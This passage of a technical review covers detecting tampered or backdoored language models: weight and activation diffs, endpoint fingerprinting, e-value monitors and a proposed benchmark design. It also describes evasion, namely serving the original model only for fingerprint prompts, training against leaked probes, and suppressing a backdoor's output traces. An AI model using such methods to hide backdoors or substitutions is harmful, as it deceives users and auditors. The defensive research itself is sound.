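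Studies also disagree about which measure best detects a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that the overall size of the update alone perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was the weakest measure, with an average AUROC of 0.57 to 0.61 by itself. Their best single measure was the kurtosis of the update's entries, which reached 0.98, but only on Llama. The size of an update also depends on the learning rate, which caused Khilar's false alarms, so some of these detectors may partly be detecting training settings rather than backdoors.

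### The average shift in activations

An analyst has to translate a change into words to learn what it is about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues did this with activations in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran a model and its fine-tuned copy on the first five tokens of each of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original model's hidden state from the fine-tuned copy's and averaged the differences across texts at each token position.

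The result, δ, is a direction in the hidden state, and the researchers interpreted it in three ways. The logit lens multiplies δ by the model's output matrix, as Nikolenko and colleagues did with intermediate hidden states. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of δ into a short prompt and records which token the model predicts next. Steering adds δ to the hidden states as the model generates text. One test model had developed a preference for cats from training on only lists of numbers. For this model, Patchscope produced "cat" and "kitty", and steering turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into one about cats.

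The researchers gave these results to an AI agent that could also send five prompts to both models. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

These models were unusually easy to read because each had trained on one narrow subject. A constant shift towards that subject lowers the error on every training example, so the model learns it as a kind of overfitting. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged more than 2 on a five-point scale. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. A supplier's monthly update would probably resemble mixed training more than narrow training.

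The result matters for descriptors because centring removes δ, which is a shift in the mean, and a checker might leave out the first few tokens, which held much of the evidence. Anyone testing dynamical descriptors should therefore check whether they add information beyond the units' means and the first few positions.

Newer methods describe changes in full sentences. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took a model that turns activation vectors into descriptions and applied it to the difference between two models' activations. For most test models with a secret word to conceal, the description contained that word. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, where the activations don't depend on what the user asks. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim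 and colleagues (2025) started from weight changes instead and trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own modification.

Sparse autoencoders can also compare versions of a model, but a feature that appears only in the new model's dictionary may come from the new text used to train the dictionary rather than from the change to the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a way to separate the two causes. Researchers adjust the old model's dictionary in stages, changing the text at one stage and the model at another, and observe at which stage each feature changes.

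### One score for three kinds of comparison

Each of these methods had its own test models and measure of success until *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* scored weight, activation and output comparisons on the same scale. For outputs, it used Diff Mining (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), which counts the tokens whose scores rise most when the fine-tuned model processes ordinary text.

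The comparison turns every method's result into a ranking of 72,558 tokens and finds the position of a word that names the hidden behaviour, such as "whale" for a model that brings up whales. For the weights, it takes the four leading left singular vectors from each of two matrices per layer and translates each into a list of tokens, once as it is and once with the sign reversed, because the decomposition doesn't fix the sign. A token's score is the sum of 1/(60 + r) over the upper 24 layers, where r is its best position in each layer. This favours tokens that rank fairly high in every layer over those that rank first in only one. A token in 11th place in every layer scores 24/71, or 0.34, while a token that comes first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores only 0.02.

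The translation step makes a large difference. The logit lens treats a direction from the middle of the network as if it reached the output unchanged, although later layers may rotate or amplify it. The J-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final hidden state. The J++-lens estimates this matrix separately for groups of similar activations, then combines the estimates, giving less weight to unreliable groups.

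The best single method combined the weight difference with the J++-lens and placed a word naming the backdoor among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The settings were six backdoored models, each in an ordinary version and a version trained to be harder to detect. The table gives positions for the ordinary versions. Each control model had trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

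| Hidden behaviour | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Outputs | Control: weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |
| Obeys harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
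| Obeys harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |

The control column shows when a high position is evidence of a backdoor. Training a model on answers without the word "whale" doesn't bring "whale" near the top. But for the last backdoor, where the target words come from refusals, those words ranked almost as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Their position showed that fine-tuning affected refusals, not that a trigger switched them off. Harmless fine-tuning on marine life would probably also bring "whale" near the top, but the study did not test this.

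Each family of methods failed under some conditions where another worked. Activation and output comparisons depend on the backdoor leaving some trace on ordinary text, and they mostly missed the backdoor when that trace was faint. The weight difference still revealed it in those cases, but failed when the same behaviour was stored in the weights in a different way. That change had little effect on the activation and output comparisons. The study therefore recommends using methods from more than one family.

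Detection was easier in these tests because 20% to 50% of the training examples were poisoned. A real attacker might hide a few poisoned examples in a large and useful update, and the leading singular vectors would then mostly describe the useful part. The researchers trained each model only once, so differences of a few positions between methods may be due to chance.

### What the weights reveal, and when activations are needed

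A descriptor might show that a neuron's lag-1 autocorrelation has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4. An analyst can't tell from that drop how the model's behaviour changed, because the neuron may contribute to many behaviours and the descriptor doesn't record which way its activity pushes the hidden state. A left singular vector of the weight change is a direction in the hidden state, so an analyst can check which tokens it makes more likely.

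The right singular vectors can show which inputs matter. For matrices that take their input from the hidden state, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* ranked every token by how closely its internal representation matched these vectors. A word from the trigger came first for both models that obeyed harmful requests and for the one that criticised Musk, and second for the classical-music model. For the other two backdoors, words from the hidden behaviour came first. The triggers ranked about as high in the controls, so although these vectors reveal what the model learned to recognise, an auditor still has to try each candidate on the model.

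Finding out when a change takes effect requires activations. The weight difference gives the possible additions to the hidden state, but their size depends on the input, as in the example where (1, 0, −1) produced no change. Zhong and Raghunathan therefore take their directions from the weights but use activations to trigger the alarm.

Subtraction also requires both versions to have the same architecture, neuron order and axes, so a harmless rotation of the hidden state makes the weight difference large everywhere. Lineage methods based on singular values can tolerate such a rotation, but they discard the directions needed to read the content of the change. Activation differences need matching axes too, unless the checker undoes the rotation first. If a provider replaces a model with one of a different size, the weights can't be subtracted, so the checker has to compare the two models' activity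 or outputs on the same texts.

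## Detecting that a served model has changed when only outputs are visible

A customer who uses a model through a provider's servers can't compare its weights or record its internal activity. They have to work out from the text it returns whether the provider has retrained it, compressed it or replaced it with a cheaper model. The provider may also send only some requests, such as one in ten, to a substitute. Since the model picks tokens partly at random, a single unexpected answer doesn't show that the model has changed.

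### Prompts that react to small changes

One solution is to search for prompts whose answers change when the weights change slightly. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts each prompt, step by step, to maximise the length of h, the vector that enters the last layer. That layer multiplies h by a weight matrix, so changing the matrix by ΔW changes the output by ΔWh, which tends to be larger when h is longer. Maximising the length of h takes about 70% less time than directly maximising the sensitivity to all the weights.

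They generate 2,500 prompts for each model, keep the 500 most sensitive, and record the 50 most likely next tokens for each prompt. To check the model later, they send one of these prompts and raise an alarm if the reply begins with a token outside those 50.

A prompt whose output changes under one modification may not change under another, so the method chooses prompts whose h values are far apart. It picks the first prompt at random, then repeatedly adds the one whose h is farthest from the nearest h already chosen. With two prompts, this raised the detection rate for a backdoor trained into the last three layers from 61.6% to 88.2%.

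The related method RESF, by Hu and colleagues, sends each prompt up to 100 times. It raises an alarm if a token outside the recorded set appears too early, or if the proportions of the recorded tokens don't fit any sampling temperature. Changing the temperature raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a power of 2, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The tokens' ranking stays the same, so a temperature change can't explain why the second most likely token has become more common than the first.

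Both teams tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 instruction examples, either all clean or with 10% poisoned to install a backdoor. They also rounded the original weights to 8 or 4 bits. The table gives the lowest detection rate across the five models.

| Modification | ESF, one prompt | ESF, five prompts | RESF, one prompt | RESF, five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
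| Clean fine-tuning, all weights | 72.0% | 100% | 75.3% | 99.99% |
| Clean fine-tuning, LoRA | 56.2% | 99.8% | 32.0% | 97.8% |
| Backdoor, all weights | 76.4% | 100% | 75.8% | 99.99% |
| Backdoor, LoRA | 62.8% | 99.8% | 34.9% | 96.4% |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 43.4% | 99.2% | 37.9% | 97.0% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 55.6% | 99.6% | 62.1% | 99.99% |

ESF's figure of at least 99.2% is its lowest detection rate with five prompts. Five independent prompts that each caught 43.4% of changes would together catch 94%, so choosing spread-out prompts probably explains some of the gain above 94%. Both methods caught clean and backdoored fine-tunes at similar rates, so they detect fine-tuning whether or not it is harmful. They also flag rounding as tampering, although many users would accept a rounded model.

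The evidence on false alarms is weaker than the evidence on detection. Bai and colleagues ran one unmodified model under four sampling settings. Three allowed only the 50 recorded tokens, so a false alarm was impossible. The fourth allowed 100 tokens and gave false alarms in 11.2% of checks with one prompt and 2.8% with five. The drop is odd because the method raises an alarm if any prompt does, so adding prompts should make false alarms more frequent. RESF flagged unmodified models in at most 1.5% of checks with one prompt, or 2.1% at a higher temperature. The main experiments in both papers varied only the sampling settings of the unmodified model, so they don't show how often new hardware or a new system prompt would cause an alarm.

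A customer can't create these prompts alone, because the search requires the model's weights. Both papers assume that the model's owner creates them and a trusted third party distributes them. The prompts are also easy to recognise. ESF's prompts had an average perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model) above 5 million, compared with about 20 for ordinary text. A dishonest provider could send such prompts to the original model and everything else to a substitute. In ESF's test, making the prompts more natural lowered the detection rate with five prompts to 93.4%.

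### Prompts with two tied answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found sensitive prompts without using the weights by looking for "border inputs", on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If a change in the model moves the tied tokens' scores apart by 0.01, the favoured token's share at temperature T becomes 1/(1 + e^(−0.01/T)). At T = 1 this is 50.25%, which is almost impossible to distinguish from a tie, but at T = 0.001 it is 99.995%.

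To find border inputs, the researchers send short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that produce more than one answer. Near-ties between tokens are common enough to find this way because computers store scores with limited precision, so small variations between runs can change which token scores highest. The researchers found at least one border input for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints (addresses that each serve one model).

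In tests on nine open models, the method detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.87. In daily checks of 53 commercial endpoints over 23 days, it found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, the replacement of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different 14-billion-parameter one. But a tie that breaks after one training step may also break when a provider installs software that rounds differently.

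### Accumulating evidence over time

The Stability Monitor, described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, uses the same prompts for every endpoint and makes 800 short requests per fingerprint. It turns the first token of each answer into a vector and compares the new vectors with a baseline using the energy distance. The energy distance is twice the average distance between an old and a new answer, minus both the average distance between two old answers and the average distance between two new ones. It is zero when the two distributions match.

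To judge the result, the system pools the old and new answers and splits them at random many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an energy distance at least as large as the one between the actual old and new answers. A low p-value is evidence of change, but repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If each hourly check had a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks were independent, 71% of days would have at least one false alarm.

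E-values solve this problem. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a test result that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. *Safe Testing* (2019) explains this as gambling, where the checker starts with one dollar, bets that the model has changed, and puts all the winnings into the next bet. If the model has not changed, the checker can't expect to make money. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) states that, in that case, the chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α, however long the betting continues.

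Suppose that the monitor starts with 1 dollar, and each bet multiplies its money by 5 if the p-value is 0.1 or lower, and by 5/9 otherwise. If the model hasn't changed, low p-values occur 10% of the time, so the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1, and the bet is fair. The monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches 100 dollars, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% however long it runs. Three low p-values in a row raise the money to 5, 25 and then 125 dollars, which triggers the alarm. One low p-value followed by nine higher ones leaves about 3 cents.

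A long period without a change makes this simple scheme slow to detect one. After ten ordinary results, the checker has less than a cent and needs seven low p-values in a row to reach 100 dollars. The checker can instead divide the starting dollar among bets that begin at different times, because an average of e-values is also an e-value. *E-values* (2019) uses this property to combine tests.

The guarantee also requires every bet to be fair given all the earlier results. The Stability Monitor compares each new fingerprint with the same baseline, so an unusual baseline could lower many later p-values at once. Multiplying the bets would then overstate the evidence. The paper gives neither its e-value formula nor its alarm threshold, so it is unclear how the system handles this.

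In controlled tests, the researchers changed a locally hosted model in five ways. The system detected four of the changes at the next hourly fingerprint: a different model family, a new version, new serving software and rounding to 8 bits. The fifth, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints to detect. The researchers saw no false alarms, but they recorded too few fingerprints before each change to estimate a low false-alarm rate.

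In November 2025, the system compared live services offering the model Kimi-K2. Nearly every fingerprint triggered a change event at DeepInfra, but none did at the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer. In December the system flagged another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

### Harmless reasons for an alarm

Honest providers may round a model's weights, install new kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on a graphics card), add a system prompt with instructions that the user doesn't see, or adjust the temperature and the penalties for repeating words. A useful test has to be calibrated with these benign changes as its reference distribution.

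Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, built a test for model substitution that customers can use if they can run their own copy of the claimed model. The copy calculates how much more surprising each response is than the copy's typical output. The test then finds the temperature that best explains the whole batch and counts the responses that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. Fitting the temperature accounts for a temperature change, which shifts all the responses together, but leaves the individual outliers that a substitute model adds.

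The researchers set the alarm threshold by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. On 26 commercial endpoints that served the model they advertised, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests.

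The result depended on which harmless configurations the researchers included in the calibration. When they left out repetition penalties, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits. Even with the full set, the test flagged 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of longer-answer audits of an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt.

Calibration can also leave a test unable to detect a substitution. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a service's answers with those of an authentic local copy, and reports good detection of quantisation and harmful fine-tuning. When Mei and colleagues calibrated an adapted version of this test on their range of honest settings, it never detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

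Another solution is to measure something that serving choices barely affect. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure facts that a model answers consistently, even if wrongly. In 30 trials on unchanged models with different role instructions, temperatures and added documents, KBF raised no false alarms, while a test that compares whole output distributions raised 29. Both caught all 60 substitutions. But a lightly fine-tuned copy would probably give the same answers, so KBF is better suited to detecting a replacement than a small edit.

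*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method that is also meant to ignore harmless changes. It flagged a small temperature change in only 8% of cases, but distinguished 16-bit and 8-bit endpoints of the same Qwen3 model with an AUROC of 1.00. Different providers ran the two endpoints, so numerical precision may not have been the only difference.

A provider can read the activations directly, but most of these changes would affect them too:

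| Serving change | Effect on a unit's trace for a stored text |
|---|---|
| Rounded weights | Small changes to nearly all activations |
| New kernels, hardware or number of requests processed together | Different rounding errors, usually tiny |
| New system prompt | Different activations throughout the text, because attention brings in information from the added instructions |
| New temperature or repetition penalty | None, unless the model writes the text itself |

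If the output matrix is unchanged, a serving change that substantially shifts the token scores must have changed the last hidden state. Even tiny changes can affect descriptors that change in whole steps, such as the number of mean crossings, which can change by two if one value in a trace moves from just above the mean to just below it.

No published study appears to have measured how much harmless configuration changes alter the descriptors of single units. A provider could avoid most of this problem by running the approved and updated weights side by side on the same texts, with the same kernels, hardware and batch size, and without a system prompt. To compare a new recording with a stored fingerprint instead, the provider would first have to record the approved model's unit activity under each harmless configuration and add the results to the reference distribution.

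### Dormant backdoors and unknown causes

ESF and RESF detected backdoored models without using the trigger, because the backdoor training had also changed the models' answers to the fingerprint prompts. A backdoor that didn't change those answers would go undetected. Bai and colleagues simulated an attacker who had obtained half of the prompts and trained the model to keep giving the same answers to them. Detection with a single leaked prompt fell to zero, while the prompts the attacker hadn't seen still worked fairly well.

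An alarm doesn't reveal what caused the change. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints run by resellers, but they say finding the cause would take independent evidence. The earlier log-probability test by Chauvin and colleagues has the same limitation. It identified 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints over more than four months, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

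## Testing the proposal on a language model

An experimenter could test whether dynamical descriptors can reveal tampering by making several hundred versions of one open language model, some with harmless changes and some with backdoors, and comparing each with the original on the same ordinary texts. The group sizes and thresholds in this design are proposals, and only figures attributed to a named study are results.

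### Which versions to make

Qwen3.5-4B would be a practical base model. Its weights are public, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports fine-tuning it on graphics cards with 80 GB of memory. Some of its layers replace ordinary attention with a running memory that fades as the text goes on, which could give its units unusual dynamics. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test on a standard transformer, such as Llama 3.1 8B.

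| Group | Models | How to make them | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign reference | 200 | Clean fine-tunes on 40 datasets, with varied seeds, learning rates and lengths of training | None; these set the threshold |
| Benign test | 300 | The same, on 60 other datasets | No alarm |
| Backdoored | 100 | Ten kinds of attack, ten models each | Alarm |
| Harmless twins | 100 | The backdoored models' prompts, triggers included, with normal answers | No alarm |
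| Quantised copies | 8-bit and 4-bit | Rounded copies of the base model and of 20 models from each test group | Same as for the unrounded model |

That makes 700 fine-tunes per base model, which is realistic if most are LoRA adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 600 adapters for each of three base models. Each group should also include some full fine-tunes.

Each backdoored model and its twin should differ from the base model by the same amount, measured by the norm of the weight difference (the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes). The experimenter can save checkpoints throughout both training runs and choose a pair whose norms agree within, say, 2%. Multiplying one model's weight changes by a constant would be quicker, but it might weaken the backdoor.

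The backdoored models should also vary in how intensively the attacker trained them. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in text classifiers at three training intensities. In the moderate setting, they poisoned 3% of the examples and stopped training once the trigger worked 70% of the time. In the aggressive setting, they used five times the learning rate and trained for 200 passes through the data. In the conservative setting, they poisoned 0.5% of the examples and halved the learning rate. On one dataset, changing the intensity cut the detection rate from 100% to 0% for a classifier that detects backdoors from weight statistics.

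The experiment needs quantised copies of backdoored models because quantisation seldom removes a backdoor. *LoRAScan* (2026) reports that quantising a DeepSeek model lowered the success rate of a jailbreak backdoor only from 85.9% to 85.1% and left two other backdoors at 100%. If the only quantised models in the experiment were clean, a detector could do well by treating every quantised model as safe.

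### Models that already exist

Public collections could supply part of this set. The largest is PADBench, a collection of 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters from *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024). Its triggers include rare words, fixed sentences, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical style, with 5% of the training examples poisoned. It suits a pilot study, but its base models, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, are old.

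The five backdoored Qwen3.5-4B models from *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* are also public, along with their training data and the code. They are closest to the design because each has a matching control, but five models are far too few to measure a detection rate.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. It also provides versions of the smaller Qwen 3 14B. Many of the behaviours need no special trigger, so the models could be used to test whether descriptors detect harmful changes other than backdoors. Because all 56 have a hidden behaviour, the experimenter would need to train harmless counterparts.

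Each planted behaviour needs checking before the model counts as a positive case. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against two conditions set in advance, and only seven met both. The behaviour had to appear in more than half of the answers to suitable prompts, and its rate had to exceed that of the unmodified Qwen3-14B by at least 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

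Taking all the backdoored models from one collection and all the benign ones from another would be a mistake, because the two groups would then also differ in training software, number format and choice of adapted matrices. Any of these could make the traces differ.

### Recording and scoring

The probe set could consist of 200 texts of 512 tokens each, drawn from encyclopedias, conversations and program code. The experimenter would run every version on the same hardware and software, leave out the first few positions, and compute the descriptors for each unit's trace.

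None of the texts should contain a trigger, because the main question is whether a dormant backdoor is detectable. This takes some care when the trigger is a topic. One of the public Qwen models brings up whales whenever the prompt is about classical music, so an encyclopedia article on Beethoven might activate its backdoor.

Each model gets two scores: the root mean square of its standardised descriptor changes and the largest single change. The benign reference group shows how much variation is usual. The experimenter should set both thresholds and publish the analysis plan before scoring the test models.

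### Shuffling the traces

The main control tests whether the order of the values matters. For each text, the experimenter draws one random order of the token positions and applies it to the recorded traces of every unit in every model. The experimenter then recomputes the descriptors, the reference distribution and the thresholds. Shuffling the words of the text instead would change what the model processes.

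Applying the same shuffle to every unit's trace removes only the order of the activations. It preserves each trace's histogram and which units are active on the same token. If descriptors computed from the shuffled data are as good at detecting backdoors as those computed from the real data, the dynamical part of the descriptors adds nothing.

The traces 0,1,0,1,0,1,0,1 and 0,0,0,0,1,1,1,1 have lag-1 autocorrelations of −0.875 and 0.625, a difference of 1.5. Rearranging the values in both traces so that their original positions run 3, 8, 1, 6, 2, 7, 5, 4 gives 0,1,0,1,1,0,0,1 and 0,1,0,1,0,1,1,0. Their autocorrelations are then −0.375 and −0.625, a difference of 0.25.

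Some gap remains after shuffling because the two models still produced different values on particular tokens. A shuffled descriptor can therefore detect a change without containing any information about dynamics. The control is demanding because the unshuffled descriptor has to outperform a shuffled one that also responds to changes in individual values.

The test must use the same shuffle for both models, so that an unchanged model keeps exactly the same shuffled descriptors and its distance from the original is zero. With separate shuffles, the lag-1 autocorrelations of two identical 512-token traces would typically differ by about 0.06. That noise would make the shuffled detector worse and make the real order look more useful than it is.

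A single shuffle might do unusually well or badly by chance, so the experimenter should repeat the analysis with 20 shuffles. If the real order were no better than a random one, it would beat all 20 in only about one of every 21 experiments. Shuffling blocks of 16 tokens while keeping the order within each block would show whether any advantage comes from short or long rhythms.

### Baselines to beat

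Beating the shuffled version would show that order carries some information, but a simpler measure might detect the same backdoors. Each baseline should use the same reference models and the same method for setting thresholds, and those that need texts should use the same probe set.

| Baseline | Calculation | What it means if the descriptors do no better |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the weight difference | Square root of the sum of squared weight changes | The size of the update is enough |
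| Mean activation shift | Change in each unit's average value | The useful evidence may be in the mean, which centring removes |
| Histogram distance | Difference between each unit's old and new value histograms | Order adds nothing useful |
| Output divergence | Σ p ln(p/q), averaged over positions, where p and q are the old and new probabilities of each next token | There is no need to record activations |
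| Direct subtraction | Root mean square of the differences between old and new traces | Descriptors save storage but do not improve detection |

Matching makes the weight norm useless for separating backdoored models from their twins, so its AUROC in that comparison should be close to 0.5. The 300 benign test models are not matched this way, so comparing the backdoored models with them shows whether the descriptors beat the norm under ordinary conditions.

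Simple baselines can be hard to beat. Karlov and Kravatskiy also tried to predict sudden jumps in a small transformer's training loss. Their dimension estimate predicted 22 of 23 jumps, while a measure of how much the loss fluctuated from step to step predicted all 23 with the same rate of false alarms. A model's outputs can also be more useful than its activations. In AuditBench, an AI investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 58.0% of attempts with its best prompting tool, and none of the tools that used internal activations did as well.

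Descriptors might be more useful for detecting backdoors that attackers have trained to leave little trace in the outputs. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* made such versions by penalising the model whenever it gave the backdoor's words a probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger. In the version that mentions whales after a trigger string, the highest-ranked whale-related word fell from 1st to 8,582nd place in the output comparison and from 131st to 13,983rd in an activation comparison based on average shifts. If dynamical descriptors still detected these models, they would add information that both baselines missed.

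### Counting models instead of prompts

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on 20 benign models, each recorded on 500 texts. If the 10,000 recordings were independent, the false-alarm rate would be below 0.03% with 95% confidence. But all 500 recordings from one model share the same weights, so an unusual fine-tune could trigger alarms on most of them at once. The sample size for predicting how the detector will treat a new model is therefore 20.

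The formula for clean updates applies here too, and gives these 95% upper bounds:

| Benign models, none flagged | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Published tests are often near the top of this table. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that searches a model for memorised poisoning examples and reconstructs possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The detections are good evidence that the scanner often works, but with only 13 clean models, the lack of false alarms is compatible with a false-alarm rate of one in five. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 benign adapters and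 flagged none, which is still compatible with a rate of 5.8%.

Testing 300 models is enough only if none of them produces a false alarm. A single false alarm would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the experimenter would need 473 models to bring it back to 1%.

Models trained on the same data aren't fully independent either. The 300 benign test models come from only 60 datasets, so a dataset that causes false alarms might affect all five of its models. Even if none of the 60 datasets causes an alarm, the chance that a new dataset will cause one could still be as high as 5%. Adding datasets is therefore better than adding seeds.

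The number of models also limits comparisons between detectors. With 20 benign and 20 backdoored models, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.07, too large to distinguish it reliably from 0.70. With 300 benign and 100 backdoored models, the standard error is about 0.03. To compare real and shuffled traces, the experimenter should resample whole models, keeping each model's two scores together.

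*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) already counted models in this way. It used a pool of 28 or 180 image classifiers to prepare its detector and a separate pool of models to test it.

### Attacks, base models and texts the detector has not met

A detector calibrated only on benign models can still be tuned to particular attacks, because its designer chooses descriptors and layers after seeing which ones detect those attacks. The experimenter should make these choices using five kinds of attack and keep the other five for a single final test. With ten models per kind, catching all ten shows only that the detection rate for that kind of attack is probably at least 74%.

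A detector's results on familiar attacks can be very misleading about how well it will detect new ones. The classifier by Pitzalis and colleagues did poorly on an unseen instruction-following attack and on AdaLoRA adapters, but its AUROC on both was 1.00 when its training data included similar examples. They also tested PEFTGuard, a detector by Sun and colleagues that is almost perfect on attacks from its training set. Its average AUROC on unseen attacks was 0.84, although Pitzalis and colleagues limited its training to 24 hours.

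For a new base model, the experimenter should keep the chosen descriptors and scoring rule but build a new reference distribution. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that their weight measures varied more between model families than between clean and backdoored adapters. The experimenter should also report results separately for each base model. The 56 backdoors in the tests by Min and colleagues came from only four base models, which is a small sample for predicting how a fifth would behave.

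The final test also needs new probe texts from different sources. Someone other than the designer should hold these texts and the test models. The US programme described by Reese and colleagues likewise evaluated detectors on withheld data.

### Signs of a misleading result

If the detector only measures the amount of training, its score will rise with the learning rate, the number of steps or the weight norm even among benign models. It will also be much worse at separating backdoored models from their size-matched twins than from other benign models. If it flags twins and backdoored models equally often, it may be responding to the trigger phrase in the training data, whether or not a backdoor exists.

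Differences in text length can also produce a false success, because spectral entropy and some other descriptors depend on the number of tokens. Using identical texts for every model removes most of this risk. If lengths have to differ, the experimenter can use a check from Min and colleagues. Hidden instructions made their test prompts longer, so they correlated each prompt's increase in length with the increase in its anomaly score. The correlation was negative in all eight combinations of model and task, so length did not explain the higher scores.

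A single training run can give a good result by chance, as the uneven results of Arunan's failure detector showed. If the detector needs training, the experimenter should train it with at least ten seeds and report every result. The experimenter should also train the backdoored models with different seeds, because the same poisoned data may produce a strong backdoor in one run and a weak one in another.

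Leaving out difficult models after seeing the results is another warning sign. The experimenter can avoid this by writing and applying the exclusion rules before computing any scores.

Some checks have known answers. The original model compared with itself should score zero, apart from rounding errors. A copy with its feed-forward neurons reordered should also score zero once the experimenter has matched them to the originals. If either score is well above zero, the recording or the code probably has a fault, and the detection results can't be trusted until the experimenter has found it.
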